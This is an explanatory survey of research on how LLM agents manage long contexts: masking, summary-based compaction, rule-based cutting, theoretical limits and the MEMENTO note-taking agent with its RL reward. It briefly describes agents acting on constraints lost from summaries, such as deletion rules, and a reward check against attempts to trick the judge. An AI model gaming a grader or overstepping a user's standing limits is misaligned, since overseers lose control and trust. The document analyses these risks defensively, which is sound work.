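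Masking increased the search agents' tool calls on BrowseComp-Plus by 20 to 92 per question. As with discard-all, part of the gain may come from more searching. GPT-OSS-120B made almost 70 extra calls per question with no net gain, because masking corrected about as many of its answers as it made wrong. For Qwen3.5-35B, masking corrected about three answers for every one it made wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention three Qwen models gave to earlier parts of the record at the start of each new thought, to find out why hiding so much text does so little damage. Earlier reasoning received 53.7% of the attention and observations only 25.6%, although observations took up most of the record. Most of the attention to observations went to the latest few. The agents also mostly went back to the newest page or the very first, and seldom to pages from the middle of a run. Masking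 therefore mostly hides text that the model was barely using. But these are averages, so an occasional old result could still contain the one fact the agent needs.

Masking helped in one pair of runs and hurt in another. In the pair where it helped, the agent had to name the guitarist who founded a certain band at school in the 1970s and died in 2003. Without masking, the agent settled on a Moroccan group and gave a wrong name after 24 rounds. With masking, it went through a series of wrong bands but kept searching, and found the right guitarist, Frank Leepa, after 36 rounds.

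The other question was when a musician's relationship had ended. According to an interview, it ended in June 2023 and he announced the break-up in August. Without masking, GPT-OSS-120B opened the interview and answered June. With masking, it saw both dates in a search result but never opened the interview. It later read a news story about the announcement and answered August. Zhang and colleagues blame the masking, because it had hidden the search result with the June date by then. But the agent had also written both dates in one of its early thoughts, which masking leaves in place. The June date was probably still in the prompt, and the agent could still have opened the interview, but by the fourteenth round it had written that the answer was August and didn't go back to check.

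## Replacing the history with a summary: what CompAct-Bench measured

Masking can't stop a prompt from growing, so a long enough run needs compaction, which replaces part or all of the scratchpad with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. In the JetBrains tests on bug fixes, summaries did no better than placeholders, but most popular coding agents still rely on summaries.

### How coding agents compact

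Earendil describes the procedure in its coding agent, Pi. Once the model has finished responding to a user message, the harness checks how close the context is to the limit. If it is close, the harness sets aside the newest messages, about 20,000 tokens by default, and puts everything before them into a separate request. That request has its own system prompt, which instructs the model to act as a summarizer instead of a coding assistant. It asks for a structured summary with sections for the goal, the progress and the key decisions, much like the briefing that one shift gives the next. The prompt then goes from

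(system prompt, tools, old messages, recent messages)

to

(system prompt, tools, summary, recent messages)

and the agent continues with the user's next message.

As with trimming, the cache still covers only the unchanged beginning, which here is the system prompt and the tools. The summary request can't use the conversation's cache because it begins with a different system prompt, so Pi can have a different model write the summary at no extra cost.

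Tirmazi and colleagues examined the source code of Codex, which sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary, then replaces the history with that summary. Afterwards, Codex displays a warning that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. They report that Claude Code first tries measures that take less compute, such as shortening large tool outputs, before it has a model write a summary.

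The harness has to act before the window is full. A request for a summary contains the history and the summarizing instructions, and it needs room for the summary itself:

history + instructions + summary ≤ context window.

If the history alone has overflowed the window, asking the same model to summarize all of it produces the same error. Codex avoids this by compacting at a threshold below the window size. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, the instructions take 1,000 and the summary takes 9,000. The history then can't exceed 190,000 tokens. If a single step can add 30,000, the harness has to compact by the time the history reaches 160,000.

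Pi also compacts after an overflow error in the middle of a turn. This can work because the compaction request leaves out the newest messages, so the older ones may fit on their own. It doesn't help if the newest tool result is larger than the window.

Since agents usually store the full transcript, they could in principle write a fresh summary from it before every call. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the agent would have to do it again for the next query. Agents therefore use a rolling summary, like the one in the JetBrains tests. If one summary leaves out a detail, later prompts won't include it unless the agent looks it up again. The agents in *Avalon-M1* (2026) can do this because the harness gives each of them access to a trace of its own earlier work.

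### A separate summarizer for search agents

*ReSum* applies compaction to web-search agents with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which their failed runs often exceeded. When the history approaches the limit, the harness passes it to a separate summarizing model. The agent then restarts from

(question, summary)

with none of its recent steps kept word for word. The summarizer picks out the evidence found so far, notes what is missing and suggests what to do next.

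The researchers, mostly at Alibaba, trained a 30-billion-parameter summarizer on more than 9,000 examples from GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model. They tested it with three sizes of the WebSailor search agent on GAIA and on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp. The table shows the average change from plain ReAct across the three benchmarks, in percentage points.

| What the harness does near the limit | 3B agent | 7B agent | 30B agent | Average |
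|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the latest 22,000 tokens | +2.4 | +0.9 | −2.4 | +0.3 |
| Summarizes with Qwen3-30B | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Summarizes with the trained version of Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | +5.4 | +1.9 | +4.5 |
| Summarizes with GPT-OSS-120B | +9.0 | +7.2 | +5.3 | +7.2 |

Summaries by the untrained Qwen3-30B helped only slightly more than deleting old text. The trained version did much better, and GPT-OSS-120B did better still. Because the summarizer also proposes next steps, part of the gain probably comes from giving a weaker agent a strong model's suggestions. This would explain why the smallest agent gained the most.

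Further training by reinforcement learning, in which the agents practised continuing from summaries, added another 4.4 points on average according to the paper's tables, but 8.2 according to its abstract.

ReSum's advantage shrinks as the context limit grows. With Tongyi DeepResearch, a stronger search agent, ReSum raised accuracy on BrowseComp by 6.8 points at a limit of 32,000 tokens and by 2.3 points at 128,000. The plain ReAct agent had to stop when it reached the limit, so these results show that continuing from a summary is better than stopping, but not how much information the summary lost.

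### Compaction in the middle of a successful run

To measure the loss, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, started from runs that had succeeded without compaction. This avoids the problem with VibeSearchBench, where the compressed runs may simply have been the ones on harder tasks. The researchers, at Tencent and two Chinese universities, proceeded as follows:

1. They had an agent attempt each task three times and kept only tasks that it solved every time. This left 79 BrowseComp questions, 96 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and 25 office tasks from an internal collection called CompanyBench.
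2. They took one successful run per task and cut it after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions.
3. The model under test condensed the history before the cut to 10% of its length in characters. The system prompt and the task stayed word for word.
4. The agent continued from the same point with the summary in place of the history. It could take only as many further actions as the original run had taken after the cut.

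The models under test only write summaries. The agent that continues the task is always Claude Opus 4.8 for search and coding and GPT-5.5 for office tasks, so differences in the scores come from the summaries. Since a longer summary would have an unfair advantage, the harness prompts the model to revise its summary until the length is within 3% of the target, with a limit of 30 calls in all. About 86% of the summaries ended up within that range, and most of the others came close.

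The table gives the share of continuations that completed the task, averaged over three attempts from each summary.

| Model that wrote the summary | Search (%) | Coding (%) | Office (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
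| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3 | 72.4 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| HY3 | 44.3 | 72.9 | 40.0 | 57.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 39.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 34.2 | 77.1 | 32.0 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 32.9 | 75.0 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2 | 70.8 | 16.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 31.6 | 66.7 | 32.0 | 48.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6 | 67.7 | 8.0 | 46.0 |

The average is 56.7%, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. Each overall score is uncertain by about six points either way, so the ranking of models with similar scores means little. The office scores are much less certain because they come from only 25 tasks.

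These figures probably overstate the damage done by summarizing. More than 90% of the failures came from running out of actions, and the limit was exactly the number one successful run had needed. A second attempt at the same task may well need more actions, even with the full history in view. Chen and colleagues compare the summaries with no history, but not with the full history under the same limit, so their results don't show how many of the failures the summaries caused.

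The compression was also harsher than an ordinary coding agent would need. At the earliest cut, the coding history averaged 2,300 tokens. Pi would have kept all of it, but here the summary had only about 230 tokens.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only when the target was to keep 10% of the history. With three of the models, they also tried targets from 5% to 80%, but measured only the length of the summaries. The models hit targets of up to 20% fairly reliably. When told to keep 80% of the long office histories, they typically kept 12% to 14%. A designer who wants to keep more of a long history therefore can't do so just by asking the model for a longer summary.

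### Why search suffers more than coding

The loss depended heavily on when the history was cut, and timing had opposite effects on search and coding. In the next table, "no history" means the agent had the task and any files it had already changed, but not the old steps or a summary. The figures for summaries are averages over all twelve models.

| Accuracy (%) | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
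|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no history | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search, summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Coding, no history | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding, summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

A search agent's progress exists only in its context, so a later cut can lose more of it and leaves fewer actions to find it again. A coding agent's changes stay in the files, so it can recover much of its progress by looking at them. The summaries made no clear difference to coding at the earliest cut. When the cut came later, they added about 14 points, presumably because the files don't show what the agent had ruled out or still meant to do.

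Some of the coding tasks were already nearly finished at the last cut, since 41% of the successful continuations from that point took no more than two actions. Still, accuracy was 86.9% when the agent had edited a file before the cut and 53.0% when it hadn't. An agent can make compaction safer by writing results to a file before the window fills.

### Omission and distortion

Chen and colleagues also checked what the summaries omitted or distorted. They had GPT-5.6-Sol, itself one of the twelve models, list what the agent needed to know at each cut, about 28 items per task. The model then compared every summary with the list, and the researchers reviewed a sample of its judgments. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, left out 25.3% and distorted 5.6%.

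A bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, shows how leaving a detail out of the summary can hurt the agent's work. Before the cut, the agent had found the cause of the bug and a helper function it could use in the fix, but it hadn't changed any files. All twelve summaries explained the cause correctly. Eight also named the function, and four of those led to a fix. None of the four summaries that left it out led to a fix. In one of those four runs, the agent spent most of its eight actions finding the function again and ran out before finishing the repair.

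Distortion can be worse than omission because the agent has no reason to check something that looks settled. One search question concerned a school with a Latin name, formed in the 1990s from a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before the cut, the agent had found Emmanuel College in Australia, which had the right history but a Hebrew name. In the original run, it kept searching and eventually found Veritas College in South Africa. But GLM 5.3 Flash listed Emmanuel College in its summary under the heading "Answer Identified". Working from that summary, the agent made a quick check and submitted the wrong answer in its second step. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, and in one of those cases the agent had found a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

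A summary can also make the opposite error and reopen a settled question, which can waste a whole run. In another search, the agent found an article that matched a rare clue but rejected it because it had eight authors instead of the required seven. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Three recorded the rejection and one noted the mismatch, and all four led to the right answer. The other eight left open that the article might still be the right one, and five of these led the agent to use up all 39 of its actions. A check that only counted preserved facts would have rated all twelve summaries about equally.

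Among the failed runs, those whose summary left out an important fact were 18 points more likely to repeat finished work. Runs that ended early were also more likely than runs that used up their actions to have a summary that presented an open question as settled (56.7% against 46.0%). These are only correlations among failures. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the successful runs had the same errors, and a summary missing a quarter of the items must often have been good enough.

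Rereading a long history can help. In one search, the agent had found no candidate after 145 rounds and about 700,000 characters. The right article had appeared in a list of results, but the agent never opened it. GPT-5.6-Sol identified the article while summarizing the history and marked it as unconfirmed. The agent then confirmed the answer in three actions, compared with 49 in the original run.

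### Cutting without rewriting

If rewriting turns guesses into facts, one solution is not to rewrite. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, describe a method for coding agents that only cuts text and needs no model to do it. The context grows untouched until it reaches a threshold. The harness then keeps the system prompt, the first user message and the latest few turns in full, and applies fixed rules to the rest:

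- cut each thought to its first 300 characters
- reduce each tool call to a short signature, such as the tool's name and the file it read
- keep tool results of up to 500 characters and drop longer ones
- drop whatever is left from the previous compaction

The last rule means that the harness never compacts a compaction. If L(t) is the text that has accumulated since the last compaction and C(t) is the compacted block, then

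C(t) = cut(L(t)),

whereas an ordinary rolling summary is

S(t) = summarize(S(t−1), L(t)).

Errors in S(t−1) can carry over into S(t) and every later summary. With cutting, each block comes directly from the original text, but everything older disappears after two compactions unless the agent has mentioned it again since. Nguyen and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch, accept this trade-off because an agent that can see something is missing will look it up again. An agent with a mostly correct summary may see no reason to. The signatures help because the agent can repeat a call to recover a dropped result.

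Cutting can also distort the history. If a thought begins "The bug is in the parser" and rules this out after 300 characters, cutting off the later text will mislead the agent just as a bad summary would.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. The table compares the method with the summaries built into the benchmark's standard harness, using Kimi K2.6. With its full context window, the model solved 59.2% of the tasks at $0.40 per task.

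| Threshold for compaction | Solved with summaries (%) | Solved with cutting (%) | Cost with summaries | Cost with cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 58.4 | 61.4 | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| 16,000 tokens | 55.5 | 61.4 | $0.26 | $0.19 |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0 | 50.0 | $0.60 | $0.25 |

At a threshold of 16,000 tokens, cutting halved the cost without lowering the success rate. Cutting had a slightly higher success rate than the full window, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Its six-point lead over summaries at the same threshold exceeds that variation. The saving comes from cached tokens, which are cheap individually but made up 78% of the bill in uncompacted runs with GLM 5.1.

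The lower price also makes repeated attempts affordable. Running each task three times with compaction and choosing among the results with a small trained classifier solved 69.7% of tasks, at 1.9 times the cost of a single run with the full window.

The argument against summaries of summaries should apply most strongly to very long runs. KernelBench tests such runs with 50 problems in which an agent repeatedly improves code for graphics chips. The score is the speedup over a standard version. With Kimi K2.7 and no compaction, almost every run filled its 256,000-token window after about 100 steps, and the average speedup was 1.30. With cutting at 128,000 tokens, the average rose to 2.23 after 200 steps and 3.58 after 400. The table compares cutting with other methods at the same threshold and step limit.

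| Method, up to 400 steps | Speedup | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the oldest turns | 2.86 | $21.52 |
| Summaries | 3.47 | $8.10 |
| Clearing old tool results, then summaries | 3.33 | $12.84 |
| CliffCompaction | 3.58 | $8.32 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the agent being able to continue at all. Ordinary summaries did almost as well as cutting and cost slightly less, so there's little sign that errors build up from one summary to the next. But the agent's best code was saved in a file, and CompAct-Bench found that history matters least in that situation. Cutting might do much worse in a long web search, where a fact from an early page may exist only in the context. Nguyen and colleagues tested only coding and terminal tasks.

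### How much a summary has to hold

Unlike cutting, which can only keep parts of the original text, summarizing can produce any text. Tirmazi and colleagues compare the two mathematically. In their model, a history X is compacted into a message of at most B bits, and a question q that arrives later must be answered from the message alone.

Computer scientists have long studied this problem as one-way communication. Alice knows X and sends Bob a single message. Bob, who apart from the message knows only q, must answer. The main theorem states that the smallest budget B that keeps the error rate at or below ε equals the length of the shortest message that lets Alice and Bob do the same. The proof is short because the summarizer has Alice's task and the model that later reads the summary has Bob's, so any method for one problem works for the other with the same errors.

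Known results about communication therefore carry over to agents. Suppose an agent has recorded the N software packages that a project depends on, out of U that exist. Later, the user may ask whether any of them appear on some list of insecure packages. If a summary could answer correctly for every possible list, one could try lists with a single package each and so recover the complete set. The summary must therefore contain enough information to reconstruct the set, which takes at least

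N · log₂(U/N) bits.

Identifying 500 packages out of four million takes about 6,500 bits. No shorter summary can correctly answer every question about whether a package is among the 500, however good the model that writes it.

Another theorem shows that rewriting can need less space than selecting. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each taking 10 bits to write down, and the agent must later say exactly which ones appeared in the history. A rewritten message can use one bit per possible item, or 1,024 bits. A method that can only keep or drop items needs up to 10,240 bits, since every item may have appeared. This advantage is theoretical, because it is an open question whether a language model can reliably write and read such codes.

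The theory covers a single compaction, and it assumes nobody chooses the question after seeing the summary. More compactions can only lose more information, but how quickly the errors grow is also an open question. The model also leaves out tools. An agent that can reopen the project's list of packages doesn't need it in the summary, so the bounds apply mainly to information that exists nowhere else.

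Tirmazi and colleagues also tested the compaction feature of Anthropic's service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses in the context and told the model that it would later have to say whether a given address had been among them. The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, less than one bit per address, and described only the kinds of addresses in the list. The model then got 50.5% to 55.5% of the answers wrong in three trials, no better than guessing. With the full list in the context, it got 2% wrong. A Bloom filter the size of the summaries, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time.

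This is a clear example of a summary that describes a list without preserving it, though few users need an agent to memorize 15,000 addresses, and the model could have written a longer summary. An agent that needs the list should keep it in a file.

### Instructions lost in the summary

A rule such as "ask me before you delete anything" is easy to leave out of a summary, because it doesn't affect the agent's work until the agent is about to delete something. In Pi, the summary replaces every message before the cut, including the user's first one, so a rule from those messages stays in context only if the summary includes it.

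The usual remedy is to pin instructions, which means keeping them outside the part the harness summarizes. ReSum pins the user's question, while CliffCompaction and CompAct-Bench pin the system prompt and the original task. Pi's users can put lasting rules in AGENTS.md, which the harness sends with every request.

Pinning doesn't stop a summary from adding to the instructions or contradicting them. In about a quarter of the failed runs in CompAct-Bench, a summary changed or lost a goal or a constraint, even though the original task was still in the prompt. In the search for the school, the agent had added "gold rush town" to some of its own queries, and every later summary included this as part of the question. In failed runs with this kind of error, the agent was 10.5 points more likely to act on an unconfirmed guess than in other failed runs. It was only 1.7 points more likely to depart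 from the constraints or the goal, perhaps because it could still read the original task. But these tasks were mostly questions and bug reports, so they reveal little about how well an agent keeps to a standing prohibition.

Pinning the first message also doesn't protect instructions that come later. Nguyen and colleagues write that their method preserves user directives in full for two compaction windows. But their printed algorithm has rules only for the agent's own messages and for tool results, so it would drop a user message from the middle of a session at the first compaction. This wouldn't show up in their benchmarks, because the user gives the whole task at the start.

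A harness could pin every user message, which would take little space in most sessions, but a pinned message may depend on text that wasn't pinned. "Delete only the files we agreed on" is useless if the agreed list was in one of the agent's own messages and the summary left it out. If the harness pins only some messages, it may keep a rule and lose the later message in which the user withdrew it. The model may also fail to follow a pinned rule. For actions that can't be undone, it is safer to have the harness require the user's confirmation before it runs the tool, since that check works whatever the summary contains.

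## Training agents to keep their own notes: MEMENTO

In most of the designs described so far, the harness decides when to shorten the record, usually by token count. It may cut in the middle of a line of inquiry, and the summarizer has to predict what the agent will need next. The model doing the task should be better at identifying when it has finished something and which details still matter, so several research groups have given it tools for editing its own context and trained it to use them.

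### Four ways for a model to edit its context

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, gave an agent two extra tools. Calling "branch" opens a separate working context for a subtask, such as finding the file that contains a bug. Calling "return" closes it, and the harness removes everything the agent did in the branch except a short message about the outcome. If the agent opens a branch with action a(2) and closes it with a(4), the record goes from

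(a(1), o(1), a(2), o(2), a(3), o(3), a(4), o(4))

to

(a(1), o(1), a(2), o(4))

where o(4) is the message. Everything before the branch stays the same, so the cache still covers it.

With a window of 32,000 tokens and up to ten branches, their trained 36-billion-parameter model scored 62.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and 58.0% on SWE-bench Verified. A ReAct agent with the same model, ordinary reinforcement learning and a window ten times as large scored 54.0% and 57.4%. The lead on BrowseComp-Plus could be chance, since the test had only 150 questions, but matching the larger window is useful in itself. Before training, folding did worse than the large window on both benchmarks (42.0% against 47.8%, and 49.2% against 55.2%). Rewarding only correct results didn't teach the agent to fold well. It kept long searches in the main thread, or stayed in a branch after finishing the subtask, so the researchers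 added penalties for both.

*AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model edit its context at every step. Along with its next action, the model chooses a range of steps and writes a summary to replace them. The range may cover only the latest step, which preserves detail, or include many earlier summaries. In one run, the agent condensed eleven fruitless steps into a single conclusion and changed direction. The trained 30-billion-parameter agent scored 36.2% on BrowseComp, and its context was only about 7,000 tokens long after 100 steps.

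Every rewrite of a summary can lose something, which is the argument for leaving some summaries alone. If a detail has a 1% chance of disappearing each time, its chance of surviving 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The 1% is only an illustration, and the KernelBench runs described earlier showed little sign of such errors building up.

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite all its notes at every step. The model keeps a single block of text that serves as both reasoning and memory, and the harness discards the rest. When the prompt contained 16 questions, the trained model answered 1.97 of them correctly on average. A model twice its size, without this training, answered 0.57 and needed almost four times as many tokens at its peak. Both scores are very low, partly because a limit of 20 turns allowed little more than one search per question.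 With two questions per prompt, the larger model did slightly better.

The most detailed set of tools comes from Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *LongSeeker*. Their search agent has five operations:

- Skip leaves the context as it is.
- Compress replaces any run of steps with a summary.
- Rollback abandons everything from a chosen step onwards and records why.
- Snippet cuts a tool result down to an exact passage.
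- Delete removes a step.

Compress could in principle replace the other four, since a summary can be any text, but Snippet copies the passage by program, so the model can't misquote a number or a name. In one run, the agent had to identify a landlocked country from clues about its literacy rate and a chameleon. It rolled back after finding that Uganda didn't match the literacy clue, and later kept only the search results that pointed to a chameleon in Zimbabwe.

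LongSeeker scored 61.5% on BrowseComp and kept its context under about 15,000 tokens over 300 steps. AgentFold scored 36.2% with a Qwen3 model of the same size, but the tools explain only part of the gap. Lu and colleagues used a sample of 200 questions, allowed 300 tool calls instead of 100, and let the agent restart up to five times with discard-all, which alone had raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 16 points.

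### How MEMENTO reads a book

In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about whole books. The longest book has 2.5 million tokens, but the agent never has more than about 20,000 in its context. The book stays outside the context, and the agent can search it by meaning or keyword, or open any range of lines with a "view" tool.

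A fourth tool saves a note on what the agent has found, which leads failed and what it should do next. Saving a note does not clear anything, so the agent can write one whenever it has made progress. The harness keeps the five latest notes, each up to 400 tokens long.

Suppose the window fills after step 12 and the agent wrote its latest note at step 9. The simplest response is a reset, after which the prompt contains only

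(task, notes)

and the agent has lost steps 10 to 12. A fold keeps them word for word:

(task, notes, step 10, step 11, step 12).

The researchers trained the model only with resets and introduced folds at test time. The two methods scored 65.4% and 66.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, and folds used about 5% fewer tokens than resets.

The notes also serve as restart points. The agent ends each answer with one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", and the harness accepts the first answer above a threshold. If an answer falls short, the harness returns the agent to an earlier note and discards the work after it. After an attempt with n notes, the first retry resumes from note ⌊n/2⌋ (half of n, rounded down), the second from the first note, and up to two more start from scratch. If no answer passes the threshold, the harness takes the most confident one.

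Zhang and colleagues present a run in which the agent had to say where Josiah, a character in the novel *Beyond the Rocks*, travels after his health improves. The agent found a passage about his illness and saved a note, which already included his trip to Paris to recover. It then searched for trips to Spain and Australia and recorded both as dead ends in a second note. A fold then cut the context from 14,325 tokens to 2,235, with no recent steps to keep because the agent had just written the note. The agent next repeated the keyword search it had started with.

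Next, the agent read the end of the book and decided on New York. In its third note, it wrote that it had verified this and only had to answer. It gave the answer with low confidence, so the harness restored the 7,767-token context from the first of the three notes. On the second attempt, the agent correctly answered Paris, with very high confidence.

In the third note, the agent recorded a guess as fact, much like the CompAct-Bench summary that listed the wrong school under "Answer Identified". Backtracking removed the note, whereas a rolling summary would probably have carried the error forward. But the recovery was partly luck, because just before the final answer the agent was still considering England and guessing what a quiz question would be about. The evidence it had hardly justified "very high".

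### Teaching the model to write notes

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already sometimes shows. Untrained Qwen3-8B wrote acceptable notes in only about 6% of its runs and often saved the same note twice in a row. The researchers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples.

To make the examples, the researchers had GLM-5.3, an open model with 753 billion parameters, answer questions in the same harness. They kept runs that ended in a correct answer, along with a few failures in which the model had expressed low confidence. They removed any notes GLM-5.3 had written, showed it the complete run, and asked it to write the notes it should have saved along the way. They left the searches and answers unchanged. This produced about 6,000 annotated runs.

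Writing notes in hindsight makes it easy to tell what mattered. But GLM-5.3 chose its later searches before the new notes existed, so some examples may show an agent repeating work that its note makes unnecessary, as the trained agent did in the run about Josiah.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, with this reward for each attempt:

R = λF·F + F(Y + λM·M + λC[1 − (Y − p)²])

- F is 1 if the harness can read the answer and the confidence level, and the checks find no attempt to trick the judge. Otherwise it is 0.
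- Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- M is 1 if the notes follow the rules and 0 if they don't.
- p is the stated confidence as a number: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.
- λF, λM and λC are weights for the format, the notes and the confidence.

Because F multiplies everything else, an attempt in the wrong format scores zero. The rules behind M require at least one note in every window except the last, and fewer than five in total. A note can't be the first tool call in a window or directly follow another note, and no two notes may be more than 80% alike. These rules check only the form of the notes, so a useless note can pass.

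The last term rewards honest confidence. If the agent has probability q of being right, the expected value of the bracket is

1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

which is highest when p = q. A wrong answer with very high confidence gets 0 from the bracket, and a wrong answer with low confidence gets 0.94. The weight λC was 0.10 for most of the training and 0.25 at the end, so a correct answer always earned more than modesty about a wrong one.

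For each question, the model made 16 attempts. The training method, GRPO, scores attempt i by how far its reward lies from the group's average:

A(i) = (R(i) − average reward) / standard deviation.

It then makes everything the model wrote in the better attempts more likely and everything in the worse ones less likely, so a note from the first window gets credit for a correct answer two windows later.

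This credit is imprecise because a bad note in a successful attempt also receives it. Pan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *ContextPilot*, illustrate the problem with two runs by another trained agent. One answered correctly despite repeated searches and poor use of its context tools. The other saved notes and cleared out old text sensibly, but gave the wrong guitarist in the question about Frank Leepa. To fix this, they restart the run from the moment of an edit, sample several continuations, and credit the edit with the average reward of those continuations.

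### What each part contributed

The test had 4,708 questions from four datasets. The researchers had trained the model on other books from three of the datasets, but on nothing from the fourth, NovelQA. Another language model graded the answers. The costs in the table are for running the whole test once.

| Model | How it ran | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Folding and backtracking | 36.9 | $37 |
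| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning only | Single window | 55.0 | $15 |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning only | Folding | 57.5 | $23 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning only | Folding | 42.4 | $58 |
| Qwen3-8B, both stages | Folding | 66.3 | $29 |
| MEMENTO, the full system | Folding and backtracking | 67.8 | $48 |
| GLM-5.3 | Folding and backtracking | 69.3 | $448 |
| GLM-5.3 | Full book in the window | 74.3 | $1,270 |
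| GPT-5.5 | Folding and backtracking | 13.1 | $2,606 |
| GPT-5.5 | Full book in the window | 56.7 | $2,577 |

Neither stage of training was enough by itself. After fine-tuning alone, the model took notes but used up its first window in 40% of its attempts and often failed to finish the task. With reinforcement learning alone, it almost stopped using resets within the first 20 training steps. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model rarely produced a useful note by chance, so the training had nothing to reward. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by almost nine points, which is good evidence that the fine-tuning examples taught the model something it wouldn't have learned through reinforcement learning alone.

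About three-quarters of the improvement over the untrained model did not depend on managing a full window, though. It presumably came from learning to search better and answer in the right format. The version trained to report its confidence scored 58.6% when it had to answer within a single window, compared with 29.6% before training. Folding raised the score to 66.9% and backtracking to 67.8%.

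The agent also didn't need to fold very often. With folding, its average run used about 14,000 tokens, which fits in one window. During reinforcement learning, the number of resets fell to about 0.15 per attempt within about 20 steps and rose only slightly after that. The length of the book matters less than it seems, because a good search goes straight to the relevant pages. The result shows that notes can help the minority of runs that would otherwise run out of room. It is weaker evidence for how an agent would do over dozens of windows, and training never went beyond three.

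Backtracking added 12.5 points after fine-tuning alone but only about one point after both training stages, even though retries used 43% of the tokens. By the end of training, the model flagged only 30–40% of its wrong answers as doubtful, so most errors never triggered a retry.

The low running cost does not include training. Reinforcement learning took about 1,000 GPU-hours, or $8,000 at the rental price the researchers use. MEMENTO saves $400 per test compared with GLM-5.3 in the same harness, so the savings would cover this cost after about 94,000 questions, or somewhat more counting the runs that produced the examples.

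### Do larger models need the training?

GPT-5.5 never wrote a note in 337 test questions. GLM-5.3 wrote no notes that followed the rules in 12,000 trial runs, and in the final test only 1.2% of its attempts that reached a fold had acceptable notes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn to manage context together with the task and the harness, and that neither prompting nor a larger model will produce this skill.

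The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Qwen3-8B was trained in this harness on thousands of questions, with a reward for writing notes in the approved style, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3 received only a description of the tools. The researchers don't report trying other prompts, showing the larger models an example note, or having the harness ask for one before a reset. CompAct-Bench showed that large models can write useful summaries when the harness asks for them. GPT-5.5 may have done poorly here because it didn't start writing notes unprompted.

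GPT-5.5's score of 13.1% also has little to do with memory, because the model gave its answer in the required format in only 21.4% of its runs. When the researchers corrected for this, it scored 57.1%, about the same as with the full book, even though it had no notes to carry between windows.

The 56.7% for the full book also needs adjusting. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on at most 100 questions per dataset, so NovelQA, its best dataset, counts for less in its average than in the other models' averages. Giving the four datasets their proper weights raises the score to about 59%, give or take about six points, and reduces MEMENTO's lead from eleven points to about nine. The harness also cut off the end of any book longer than about 205,000 tokens, whereas GLM-5.3 could read up to 900,000.

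GLM-5.3 nearly tied with MEMENTO overall, but the results varied a lot by dataset. On NovelHopQA, one of the sets MEMENTO had trained on, MEMENTO scored 72.8% and GLM-5.3 scored 43.4%. GLM-5.3 led by about 4.5 points on the other three sets together. On NovelQA, which was new to both, GLM-5.3 scored 72.1% to MEMENTO's 64.9%, even though it had almost no acceptable notes, but it is a much larger model. MEMENTO's training clearly carried over to new books and a new dataset, since the untrained model scored only 39.8% on NovelQA.

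Other studies have had more success with prompting. Lu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, without being trained to use their five operations, did better on BrowseComp with them than with summaries or discard-all at the same number of steps. In *ContextPilot*, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averaged 80.6% on four sets of long-text questions with a 256,000-token window and no tools, and 87.2% with context tools and a window of only 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B fell from 45.9% without tools to 27.6% with them, and reached 69.4% only after training. Larger models can apparently learn to use such tools from a description, at least in some harnesses, while small ones need training.

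### Should the acting model do this job at all?

The agent in *ACM* can call one tool to compress its history and another to ask questions about the original messages, which the harness saves to disk. Here too, GPT-5.5 hardly ever used either tool, perhaps because it could solve many of the tasks without them. So training a smaller model on GPT-5.5's successful runs did not improve the smaller model's search results.

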